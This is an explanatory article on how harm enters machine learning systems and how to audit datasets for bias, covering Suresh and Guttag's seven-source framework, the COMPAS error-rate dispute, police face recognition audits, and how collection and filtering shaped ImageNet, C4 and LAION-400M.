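# Sources of harm in machine learning systems and how to audit datasets for bias

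## Harm, bias and what a dataset audit examines

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in existing examples and applies them to new cases. Lenders use it to judge who will repay a loan, and courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. These systems can harm people, and some of the harm comes from the examples. A dataset audit systematically checks a collection of examples against stated questions about which people appear in it, how it portrays them, and how its makers put it together.

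Most discussion of harm from machine learning systems relies on the word "bias", which is too broad to guide a repair. Suresh and Guttag (2021) illustrate this with two invented cases in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. A colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on ratings assigned by people to predict from a résumé whether a candidate is suitable. The model selects far fewer women than men. He also collects many more samples of women, but the model's behavior does not change.

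The medical records and the hiring data can both fairly be called biased, but they need different remedies. The medical records lacked women, which collecting more women's records could fix. The hiring data used raters' opinions in place of a sound measure of who was qualified, and adding résumés doesn't fix that because each one comes with the same kind of rating.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) recounts a public quarrel about biased data in June 2020, after a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, disagreed. Without calling LeCun's statement false, Suresh and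 Guttag object that it treats data as a finished object, separate from the process that produced it, and overlooks problems that have nothing to do with the data.

### From collection to deployment

A dataset is a collection of examples. Each example has features, the recorded facts a model takes as input, and usually a label, the answer the model learns to predict. Suresh and Guttag follow a hypothetical loan-approval system through its life cycle, and their example introduces the other basic terms.

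The team starts by deciding which people the data should cover, such as residents of the state where the system will run or people who have applied for loans before. It can rarely record everyone, so it takes a sample. The features might be income, occupation, debt history and number of credit cards, and the label might be whether the person repaid an earlier loan. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that a lender can observe repayment only among people who received a loan. Rejected applicants have no label and may be missing from the data, although the model will be used to assess people like them.

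Next the team cleans the data. It estimates missing credit histories, merges detailed job titles into broad categories and rescales incomes to run from 0 to 1. Then it divides the examples into three sets. Out of 1,000 people, 600 might form the training set, which the model learns from, and 100 the validation set, which the team uses to compare versions of the model. The remaining 300 are the test set, which the team holds back until the end to see how the model performs on people who played no part in its training.

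How much a test result means depends on where the test set came from. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness, describes a collection of handwritten digits that the US standards institute NIST released. The training examples came from 2,000 census employees and the test examples from 500 high school students, so a poor score could reflect a weak model or merely a change of handwriting. But if a lender splits one pool of borrowers at random, the test set has the same gaps as the training set, and the score will not reveal them.

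During training, the program adjusts the model to reduce a measure of the difference between its predictions and the labels. The team then scores the result on the test set and often on a benchmark, a shared dataset that many teams use to compare their models. Benchmark scores transfer poorly to new data. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress in the field, though the models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one.

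The loan model outputs a score between 0 and 1, so someone must choose the cutoff above which the lender approves a loan. Someone must also design the screen that loan officers see and decide how rejected applicants can appeal. The people who apply once the model is in use are called the use population, and they may not resemble the sample. Their loans also become part of the next round of data, which will include repayments only from the people the lender approved. Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm in this process, from the state of the world before data collection to the way people use the output.

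### Harm by allocation and harm by representation

When a system rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid, it causes an allocative harm, which means it withholds an opportunity or a resource. Suresh and Guttag, who take the term from earlier work by Barocas and others, observe that this is the harm people usually think of, because it is easier to measure and more widely recognised.

Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, whether or not anyone loses a loan or a job. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and online translators have turned a pair of sentences using it into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Google responded by showing more than one translation in such cases, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe. A dataset can also do this kind of harm before anyone trains a model on it. ImageNet inherited slurs as category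 names from the dictionary database that supplied its labels, and anyone who opened the collection could find photographs filed under them.

### Two senses of "bias"

Bias can mean a systematic error in a sample or estimate or, in the moral sense, an unjust pattern. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used software that groups texts by topic to sort 6,520 articles on bias in AI, and found that technical and sociotechnical conceptions of bias coexist. Some of the articles treat bias as a setting to tune rather than a fault.

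Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same dataset can therefore be biased by one standard and sound by another. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The data are skewed relative to driving across the United States, and the car may learn local customs that fail elsewhere, but the same data may be perfectly good for driving in Pittsburgh. The skew is an engineering fault, but it need not reflect any injustice. Ekstrand and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, likewise hold that some biases have no bearing on fairness.

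Conversely, a dataset can be accurate and still preserve discrimination. Danks and London cite figures that put women at 7.8% of US aerospace engineers. A dataset with that share of women would accurately represent the profession, including the effects of whatever discrimination had kept women out. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even perfectly measured crime figures would still reflect social conditions and choices about what to define as a crime.

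Accurate data can also cause harm, depending on how people use them. Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order in the 2020/2021 school year, then could not hire teachers fast enough for the last rooms. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson uses the case against LeCun's position, since the surnames were correct and "fixing the dataset" would have meant changing people's names. Stinson also recalls a university exam hall that filled with Asian students through the same alphabetical sorting, but this disadvantaged nobody because the hall was as good as the others. An auditor therefore needs to know how someone intends to use the data to judge whether a pattern in them is unjust.

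The statistical and moral standards sometimes conflict. Danks and London imagine a model to help allocate health care, built by developers who do not want to preserve an unfair status quo. The developers might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the one that exists, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. A finding of bias is therefore hard to interpret unless auditors state which standard they used.

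### Error rates by group

A model that sorts people into two classes can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly marks as positive, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it wrongly marks as negative. Which error harms the person being classified depends on what "positive" means. A false negative denies a deserving applicant a loan if "positive" means "approve the loan", while a false positive can put a defendant in jail if it means "likely to reoffend".

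The best-known figures concern COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the US newsroom ProPublica, matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
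|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |

Overall, the score was right for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants. However, its mistakes tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white defendants.

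Chouldechova's reply, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), is that such gaps follow directly when a score that predicts equally well for both groups meets groups with different rates of reoffending. The arithmetic comes straight from the definitions. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of people with a medium or high score who go on to reoffend. Then:

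false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

In the table, *p* is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, while PPV is fairly close, at 63% and 59%. Even if PPV and the false negative rate were identical in the two groups, the difference in *p* alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica's counts and Chouldechova's algebra are compatible. The dispute is over which measure a fair tool should equalize across groups, which more data will not settle.

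Data do matter to another part of the argument, because *p* is a rate of arrests. Police watch some communities more closely than others, so the same conduct leads to arrest more often in those communities. ProPublica's dataset was also constructed incorrectly. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the error inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, when a corrected cutoff date gives 36.2%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so anyone who checked only those rates would have missed it. The first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders, so neither depends on how many people are in each group.

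### Auditing data, models and systems in use

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of an audit as a systematic and independent process for evaluating evidence about a system and reporting the findings. What an auditor can find depends on what is being audited.

A dataset audit can take place before any model exists. It can show that the heart-attack records include few women, or that the hiring labels are people's opinions. A model's behavior also depends on the training method and the decision cutoff, so a dataset audit cannot predict it.

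For a model audit, the auditor runs the finished model on test cases and compares the results across groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, did this for the face recognition software that UK police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. When the right person was in the collection, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports false match rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Other products show such gaps too. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that they persist in the US government's latest face recognition tests. An auditor can establish from such rates that a model errs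 unevenly, but not whether the cause lies in the training photographs or somewhere else.

An audit of a deployed system covers the people and rules around the model. Police chiefs learned of the disparity in false matches in September 2024 and ordered a higher confidence threshold, which greatly reduced it. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the chiefs reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Inspecting the training photographs could not have uncovered that decision. The Home Office stresses that trained staff check every potential match by eye, but only a study of the system in use can measure how many false matches they catch.

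Amsterdam's attempt to detect welfare fraud shows why a good model audit is not enough. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city found bias in testing and revised its model, but some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city dropped the system. Other authorities had examined much less. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never run code to test whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

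System audits can miss problems too. Rezk and colleagues invited 21 people to audit a search engine in workshops and learned of harms that standard metrics miss. But when the rankings seemed competent, participants became less critical and did not flag deliberate manipulation. An audit of live use may also come after the system has already harmed someone.

In a dataset audit, the auditor first establishes what the data are for, gathers records of how they were created, and chooses a reference population, the group or target distribution to compare them with. The auditor then counts who is in the data, measures how the data portray different groups, searches for harmful content, and checks the labels for errors and for accidental cues that a model could exploit. The last steps are to test how far the problems carry over into a trained model and to decide whether to repair the dataset, restrict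 its use or withdraw it.

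## Seven points at which harm enters a machine learning system

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm. Three arise in making a dataset, and four in building, testing and using a model. They call each source a "bias" because earlier writers did, but each name refers to a different cause.

### Historical, representation and measurement bias

Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data, so a model can produce harmful results even when its data is accurately sampled and measured. Suresh and Guttag's example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, computed from large collections of text. Embeddings computed from one decade's text reproduce that decade's stereotypes. "Nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men, and translation programs and chatbots built on the embeddings can repeat these associations.

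Image search raises the same problem. Women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show a higher share, according to the first version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). Measurement alone can't settle whether 5% was the right share to show, so an auditor looking for historical bias also needs a stated standard.

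Representation bias enters when a team decides whom the data should cover and draws the sample. The model then has too few examples of some people in the use population, the people the system will be used on, and works worse for them. A team may choose the wrong population, for instance by collecting data in Boston for a system that will run in Indianapolis. It may also sample the right population unevenly. For example, medical data on an infectious disease may cover only patients considered ill enough to screen. A group can have too few examples even in a perfectly representative sample. If 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, a representative sample of 1,000 of these adults contains about 50 pregnant people, and the model has only those 50 to learn from. Comparing the group's share of the sample with its share of the use population would not reveal this shortage, so the auditor also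 needs the group's absolute count and, once there is a model, its error rate for the group.

Measurement bias enters when the team chooses and records features and labels, many of which are proxies. A college that wants to predict which applicants will succeed may use grade averages as its label, and so ignore other kinds of success. The recording can also differ between groups. Suresh and Guttag imagine a company that counts workers' errors at several factories but monitors one of them more closely. More errors turn up there, and managers who trust the count will monitor that factory even more. In medicine, a diagnosis often stands in for having the disease, although doctors misdiagnose some groups more often than others. An auditor can't detect this from the diagnoses alone. The auditor needs to know who assigned the labels and how, and ideally needs a better measure of the same thing for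 some of the cases.

### Aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias

Aggregation bias arises when a team fits one model to groups for whom the same features mean different things. Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, give the example of diabetes models that rely on HbA1c, a blood measurement. HbA1c levels vary in complex ways across ethnic groups, so a single model is likely to be wrong for some patients even if the data include equal numbers from every group. In a project described by Suresh and Guttag, researchers hired people from the community to interpret Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Some phrases that would suggest aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. A team can look for aggregation bias by checking whether the same features are associated with different outcomes in different groups, or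 by comparing the single model with separate models for each group.

Learning bias arises when a technical choice during training widens performance gaps between groups. The 2019 version of the framework listed six sources of harm and omitted this one. Differentially private training, for example, limits how much a model can reveal about any individual in its data. It also reduces the influence of underrepresented examples, so the model gets worse for groups on which it already performed poorly. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, can have a similar effect because a model with limited capacity retains what it has learned about the most frequent features. To detect learning bias, a team can train several models on the same data and compare their performance gaps.

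Evaluation bias arises when a benchmark does not resemble the use population, or when the reported score hides a failure. The best-known case is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs. The software did much worse on dark-skinned women. Suresh and Guttag explain that the usual tests had missed this because dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark, Adience, and 4.4% in another, IJB-A. A product that misclassified a third of the dark-skinned women in IJB-A and 1% of everyone else would still have an overall accuracy of 97.6%. Buolamwini and Gebru exposed the problem by reporting results separately for smaller groups.

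After Gender Shades, developers tested other algorithms on more balanced sets of faces. Suresh and Guttag consider this a change in the development process, because such benchmarks reward models that work well across groups. US government tests still found demographic gaps in the related task of face recognition in 2026.

Deployment bias arises once the model is in use. People may apply it to a problem it was not built for, or its developers may have tested it as though it acted alone when in practice a person interprets the output. That person may trust the output too much, or heed it only when it confirms what they already thought. A model that did well in testing can then cause harm, and detecting that harm requires studying the people who use it.

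### The framework in symbols

Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a series of functions. Let *X* be the facts a team would like to know about people and *Y* the outcome it cares about. In the hiring example from the previous section, *X* is applicants' abilities and *Y* is whether they are truly qualified. The team cannot observe *X* or *Y* directly, so it works with recorded features *X′* and labels *Y′*.

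- Sampling, *s*, selects *n* people from a target population of *N*.
- Measurement turns *X* into *X′* through a function *r*, and *Y* into *Y′* through a function *t*.
- Training produces *f*, which predicts *Y′* from *X′*. The team wanted a function that predicts *Y* from *X*.
- Evaluation, *k*, computes a score from the model's results on a separate set of *m* examples, which may come from a different process.
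- The decision, *h*, combines the model's output for a new person with outside circumstances and determines what happens to that person.

This notation helps show why collecting more résumés did not help the hiring model. Suppose half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants are qualified, and the raters approve 80% of the qualified men, 50% of the qualified women and nobody else. The labels then mark 40% of the men and 25% of the women as suitable. With 100 women in the sample, the estimate for women would be 25%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 women, the margin would shrink to about 0.4 points, but the estimate would stay near 25% even though 50% of the women are qualified. The error remains because a larger sample changes *s*, while the fault is in *t*. The test set would not reveal this error, because the same raters labelled those résumés too.

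Fixing measurement bias therefore means changing *r* or *t*, as the Chicago researchers did when they hired people who understood the posts. Representation bias requires a change to *s*, and choosing different features or a different training objective may be a distraction. But anyone who corrects a sample also assumes that its features and labels are acceptable.

Historical bias lies in *X* and *Y* themselves, so more data drawn in the same way will reproduce it. A team can still adjust *s* to counter it by oversampling or undersampling until the data no longer show the unwanted pattern.

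For aggregation bias, the team can let *f* treat groups differently or transform the features so that they mean the same thing for everyone. Making predictions independent of group membership, a common fairness measure, probably won't help. For learning bias, the team needs a different objective or training method, though a more balanced sample may also help. For evaluation bias, the team can compute more detailed scores or build a better benchmark.

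Deployment bias is hard to repair because courts, companies and individual staff determine *h*, and developers rarely control what they do. Developers can at least show users how uncertain a prediction is. Suresh and Guttag provide no checklist of remedies because it might suggest that a complete set exists, and they accept that it is sometimes better not to deploy a system.

### COMPAS: a bad label, a dispute over errors and a change of use

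Suresh and Guttag use COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica audited, as their example of measurement bias because its data record arrests rather than crimes. Many crimes never lead to an arrest. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova cites 2015 FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many defendants counted as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, comparing the groups' error rates may be misleading.

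The evidence does not consistently support Suresh and Guttag's assumption that heavier policing distorts the label against minority communities. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes varied substantially by offense and place, and that for assault and robbery it was generally higher for white offenders. One explanation it considers is that police put fewer resources into the least serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. So an auditor has good reason to distrust arrests as a label but cannot assume which way the error runs.

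*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test for a score built on such a label. The test compares how well the score predicts re-arrest with how well it predicts something it should not track, such as race or being under 25. A score that predicts race at least as well as re-arrest is suspect. However, the test uses re-arrest as the intended outcome, so it cannot show that arrests are a good measure of crime.

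Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, later became equivant. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the new name, the company "unequivocally rejects" ProPublica's finding of racial bias. It argued that a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of re-arrest for Black and white defendants. ProPublica accepted this but answered that the mistakes still fell unequally on the two groups.

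Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score generally cannot meet both sides' demands. Northpointe's side wanted calibration, which means, for example, that in each group, 30% of the people given a 30% risk are arrested again. ProPublica's complaint was about balance, which requires that people who are arrested again have the same average score in both groups, and that people who are not arrested again do too.

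The core of the proof is short. Let *p* be the share of a group that is arrested again, *x* the average score of those people, and *y* the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated group the overall average score equals *p*, so:

*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

which rearranges to:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with *x* equal to 1 and *y* equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to both goals requires nearly equal rates of re-arrest or nearly perfect prediction.

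This weakens Suresh and Guttag's explanation of the higher false positive rate for Black defendants, which they attribute to mismeasured proxies. By Chouldechova's formula, different rates of reoffending can produce that gap even if every crime leads to an arrest. Unequal false positive rates therefore do not prove measurement bias. None of the seven sources covers a conflict between two reasonable standards of fairness.

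Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, respond that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. If the label is biased, they argue, a fairer model that scores worse against it is not necessarily worse at identifying dangerous people. They also report that models like COMPAS worsen the racial bias already in the data, which would be a case of learning bias. The evidence for this second claim is weaker than it sounds, because they treat ProPublica's file as COMPAS's training data. ProPublica assembled the file from scores that COMPAS had already issued and from later criminal records. Researchers can use it to study what a model does with those records, but not to measure how much COMPAS added to the bias in the data its makers used.

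The harm also depends on *h*. Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial, but some courts have used risk scores "off-label" to help set the length of a sentence. Chouldechova works out the effect of a simple rule that gives the shortest permitted sentence to low scorers and the longest to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between Black and white defendants would be:

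(longest sentence − shortest sentence) × (false positive rate for Black defendants − false positive rate for white defendants)

With ProPublica's rates of 44.8% and 23.5% and a range of 12 months, the difference is about two and a half months. If officials instead used the same score to decide who receives extra support, a high score could benefit a person, even though the data and the model would be identical.

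### What happens when auditors apply the framework

*Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, 2022) examines all seven sources of harm in software that checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. Pensioners in Mexico can use this software to prove by telephone that they are still alive. The study tested two publicly available models on VoxCeleb 1, a collection of YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities, and compared errors by gender and nationality.

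At a single acceptance threshold, the error rates for American men matched the average. The false positive rate for Indian women was 13 times the average, so the system was far more likely to accept an impostor in their place. Their false negative rate was 1.3 times the average. Overall, the system performed worse than average for every group of women except Americans.

The framework led Toussaint Hutiri and Ding to faults that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. About 64% of the speakers were American. One of the official test sets consisted of 40 people whose names began with E. The data's creators had used citizenship as a stand-in for accent, although people with the same citizenship can speak with very different accents. The scoring formula was also questionable:

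cost = 0.05 × false negative rate + 0.95 × false positive rate

These weights suit a system meant mainly to keep intruders out, but they suit the pensioners less well because a false negative could force an elderly person to travel to an office. The shared threshold was also worse for women, whose cost was on average 1.37 times what it would have been with a threshold tuned to each group, compared with 1.09 times for men.

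Their study also shows how hard it is to tell the sources apart. VoxCeleb's creators used face recognition to select clips, so speakers whose faces it failed to recognize were left out. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding call this historical bias, but it is equally a fault in sampling. As evidence of aggregation bias, they cite the models' worse performance for women and several nationalities. But the training data were 61% male, and a shortage of women's voices could produce the same result. They also could not say which design choice caused learning bias, because the smaller model worked better than the larger one for ten groups and worse for seven. They tested no commercial products, and some of their groups were very small.

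Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that their categories can overlap. Feedback blurs the boundaries further. When managers respond to a high error count by monitoring a factory more closely, their decision, *h*, changes the next round of measurement, *t*. Recommender systems have a similar loop because users can click only on what the system shows them. An auditor who finds a distorted label in such a system may need to change the decision rule that keeps producing it.

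### Other ways to classify bias and harm

The framework classifies the causes of harm but does not rank them by how much damage they do. Shelby and colleagues classify the harms themselves into five types, which Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) summarize in *ECHO*. Besides allocative and representational harm, they include quality-of-service harm, when a system works worse for some people because of who they are; interpersonal harm, such as a loss of privacy or control; and social system harm, such as deeper institutional inequality or damage to the environment. The poor results for Indian women's voices are a quality-of-service harm even before anyone loses money or a pension because of them.

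To connect causes with harms, Tantalaki and colleagues gave 251 people short stories about biased systems for diagnosing disease or hiring staff and asked what harm would follow. For representation bias, 60% of respondents expected a diagnostic system to damage a patient's health or well-being, and 58% expected a hiring system to make an applicant lose an opportunity. Respondents thus linked the same bias to different harms in different settings. Differences between types of bias were statistically clear only for harm to patients as a social group. The survey cannot rank the seven sources by actual severity, because it recorded only what people expected and each story had only about 16 respondents.

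In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum published an older scheme with three categories, which Jarrahi and colleagues list as preexisting, technical and emergent bias. Preexisting bias comes from society and corresponds roughly to historical bias. Technical bias comes from the design of the system, and emergent bias appears as people use it. The scheme is easy to remember, and it draws attention to systems that fit their users at first but stop fitting as the users change. But "technical" can describe both a poor sample and a poor training objective, which need different fixes.

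The US standards institute NIST distinguishes systemic, statistical and human bias. Vakali and Tantalaki describe NIST's picture of these as an iceberg, with statistical and computational bias at the visible tip and the much less studied human and systemic biases below. They use it to ask why people make the choices that Suresh and Guttag describe. A developer may pick a dataset because it is easy to get and assume that it represents everyone. Suresh and Guttag would classify the result as representation bias, so a team would know what to fix. With the NIST scheme, the team can also see that the same developer may well repeat the mistake with the next dataset.

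### Which sources a dataset audit can find

Suresh and Guttag's categories suit a dataset audit best because they tie each problem to a step in the process. An auditor with only the data and the records of how people made it can investigate some of those steps, but can't detect learning or deployment bias because neither leaves a trace in the dataset.

| Source | Where it arises | What a dataset auditor can find |
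|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | *X* and *Y*, before collection | The pattern, though judging it requires a standard from outside the data |
| Representation bias | The choice of population, or *s* | Most of it, given group labels and a suitable reference population |
| Measurement bias | *r* and *t* | Part of it, from records of how people made the labels and from measuring some cases again |
| Aggregation bias | *f*, when one model serves unlike groups | Warning signs, where the same features go with different labels in different groups |
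| Learning bias | The training of *f* | Nothing |
| Evaluation bias | *k* and the evaluation data | Who is missing from a benchmark, but not whether the team will choose a sensible score |
| Deployment bias | *h* | Nothing about actual use, only whether a proposed use departs from the documented one |

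## How collection, filtering and labelling shape a dataset

The makers of a dataset choose where to get their material, discard some of it and attach labels to the rest. Representation bias and measurement bias both enter during these steps, often because the team settled for the people it could reach, the captions that already existed or a filter that other teams were using.

### Who is easy to reach

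TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech from the late 1980s, became one of the first standard tests for speech recognition. According to *Datasets*, most of its 630 speakers worked for Texas Instruments, which helped create the dataset. About 70% were men and 92% were white, and the makers left speakers with foreign accents off the published disc.

Recruiting more widely takes time and money. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, interviewed 18 dataset creators, including one whose team had filmed people assembling IKEA furniture. The team recruited mostly students from its own computer science department, and only a quarter of them were women. The team tried to find more women but ran out of resources. A ready-made program for detecting body poses did worse on the women in the films. The program had learned from other data, although Orr and Crawford treat its worse performance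 as a consequence of the imbalance among participants. The team guessed that the program's training data had too little variety in clothing, such as the headscarves some participants wore.

Collecting from the web avoids recruitment but still favors some people over others. ImageNet's creators started from English nouns, gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and search engines, and paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check them. But the workers could only accept or reject what the searches had found. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) found that, of the images whose country could be identified, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China.

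Researchers asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet was far less confident that these showed bridegrooms than it was with ImageNet's own test pictures, and it often classified them as chain mail. The experiment measured confidence and did not produce an accuracy figure.

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested six object-recognition systems on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with monthly incomes above $3,500, and 15 to 20 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. These results describe the systems of 2019, and five of the six were commercial services, so the study cannot tie the gap to ImageNet. The study suggests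 that one cause may be searching for images in English, which was also done for ImageNet. In the study, Flickr searches for the same things in English and in Hindi returned visibly different pictures.

Web text is skewed too. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages that Google researchers used to train language models. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages they sampled. Servers in India hosted 3.4% as many pages as those in the United States, and servers in Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where an author lives, since many sites rent space abroad, but foreign hosting is unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

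### How LAION-400M was made

LAION, a non-profit founded by a German schoolteacher, built LAION-400M so that people outside large companies could train models on images and text. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe the process:

1. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the description that a website supplies for people who cannot see an image.
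2. They dropped any pair whose text had fewer than five characters or whose image file was smaller than 5 kilobytes, and removed duplicates.
3. They used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to score how well each text matched its image, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.3.
4. They used CLIP again to look for illegal content, a check that later proved unreliable on a larger LAION collection.

About 413 million image-text pairs remained after filtering. LAION published links to the images, not the images themselves, so the dataset shrinks as websites disappear. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90.7% of the images could be retrieved in September 2022.

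CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers, *a*, and a text into another, *b*. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

LAION's makers used CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers, to select image-caption pairs for their dataset. They compared each image's list with its caption's list using cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when the lists point in the same direction. CLIP learned to produce these lists from 400 million other pairs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that OpenAI gathered those pairs with about 500,000 search queries, took up to 20,000 pairs for each query, and never released the resulting dataset. LAION's makers therefore could not inspect the data used to train the model that filtered theirs.

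Alt-text describes people poorly. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of images had no alt-text. Of the images with alt-text, 10.9% had something useless, such as "blank". Many site owners write alt-text to rank higher in search results, so they may name a product and not mention the person holding it. When Hong and colleagues searched captions for "black" and "white", they found that the words overwhelmingly described clothes. Captions may also leave out that a person is white because writers treat whiteness as the default. An image with no alt-text never enters LAION-400M, and one with a vague caption may fail the CLIP test.

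### How one cutoff removes different shares of two groups

A quality or safety filter usually scores each item and discards those on the wrong side of a cutoff. Even when the cutoff is the same for everyone, it can affect some groups much more than others.

Suppose a collection has 8,000 images of group A and 2,000 of group B. Within each group the similarity scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the average is 0.25 for group A and 0.23 for group B. The share of a group that survives is:

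share kept = 1 − Φ((cutoff − group average) / 0.05)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With these invented numbers, the filter does the following:

| Cutoff | Group A kept | Group B kept | Group B's share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4,000 (50%) | 689 (34%) | 15% |
| 0.30 | 1,269 (16%) | 162 (8%) | 11% |
| 0.35 | 182 (2.3%) | 16 (0.8%) | 8% |

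A difference of 0.02 in the average scores is hard to notice when looking at individual images, but at a cutoff of 0.30 it halves group B's chance of being kept. Stricter cutoffs make the imbalance worse. The counts don't show the cause. Group B might have worse captions, or the scoring model might be worse at recognizing good captions for group B.

### What filters removed from C4, DataComp and LAION

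The makers of C4 used a cruder filter, which discarded any page containing even one word from a list of "bad" words. The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues recreated C4 without this step and got 395 million pages instead of 365 million. The missing pages held about 42 billion of the 198 billion words and punctuation marks. On average they were more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, which makes sense because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

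Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be discarded. The researchers read a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages.

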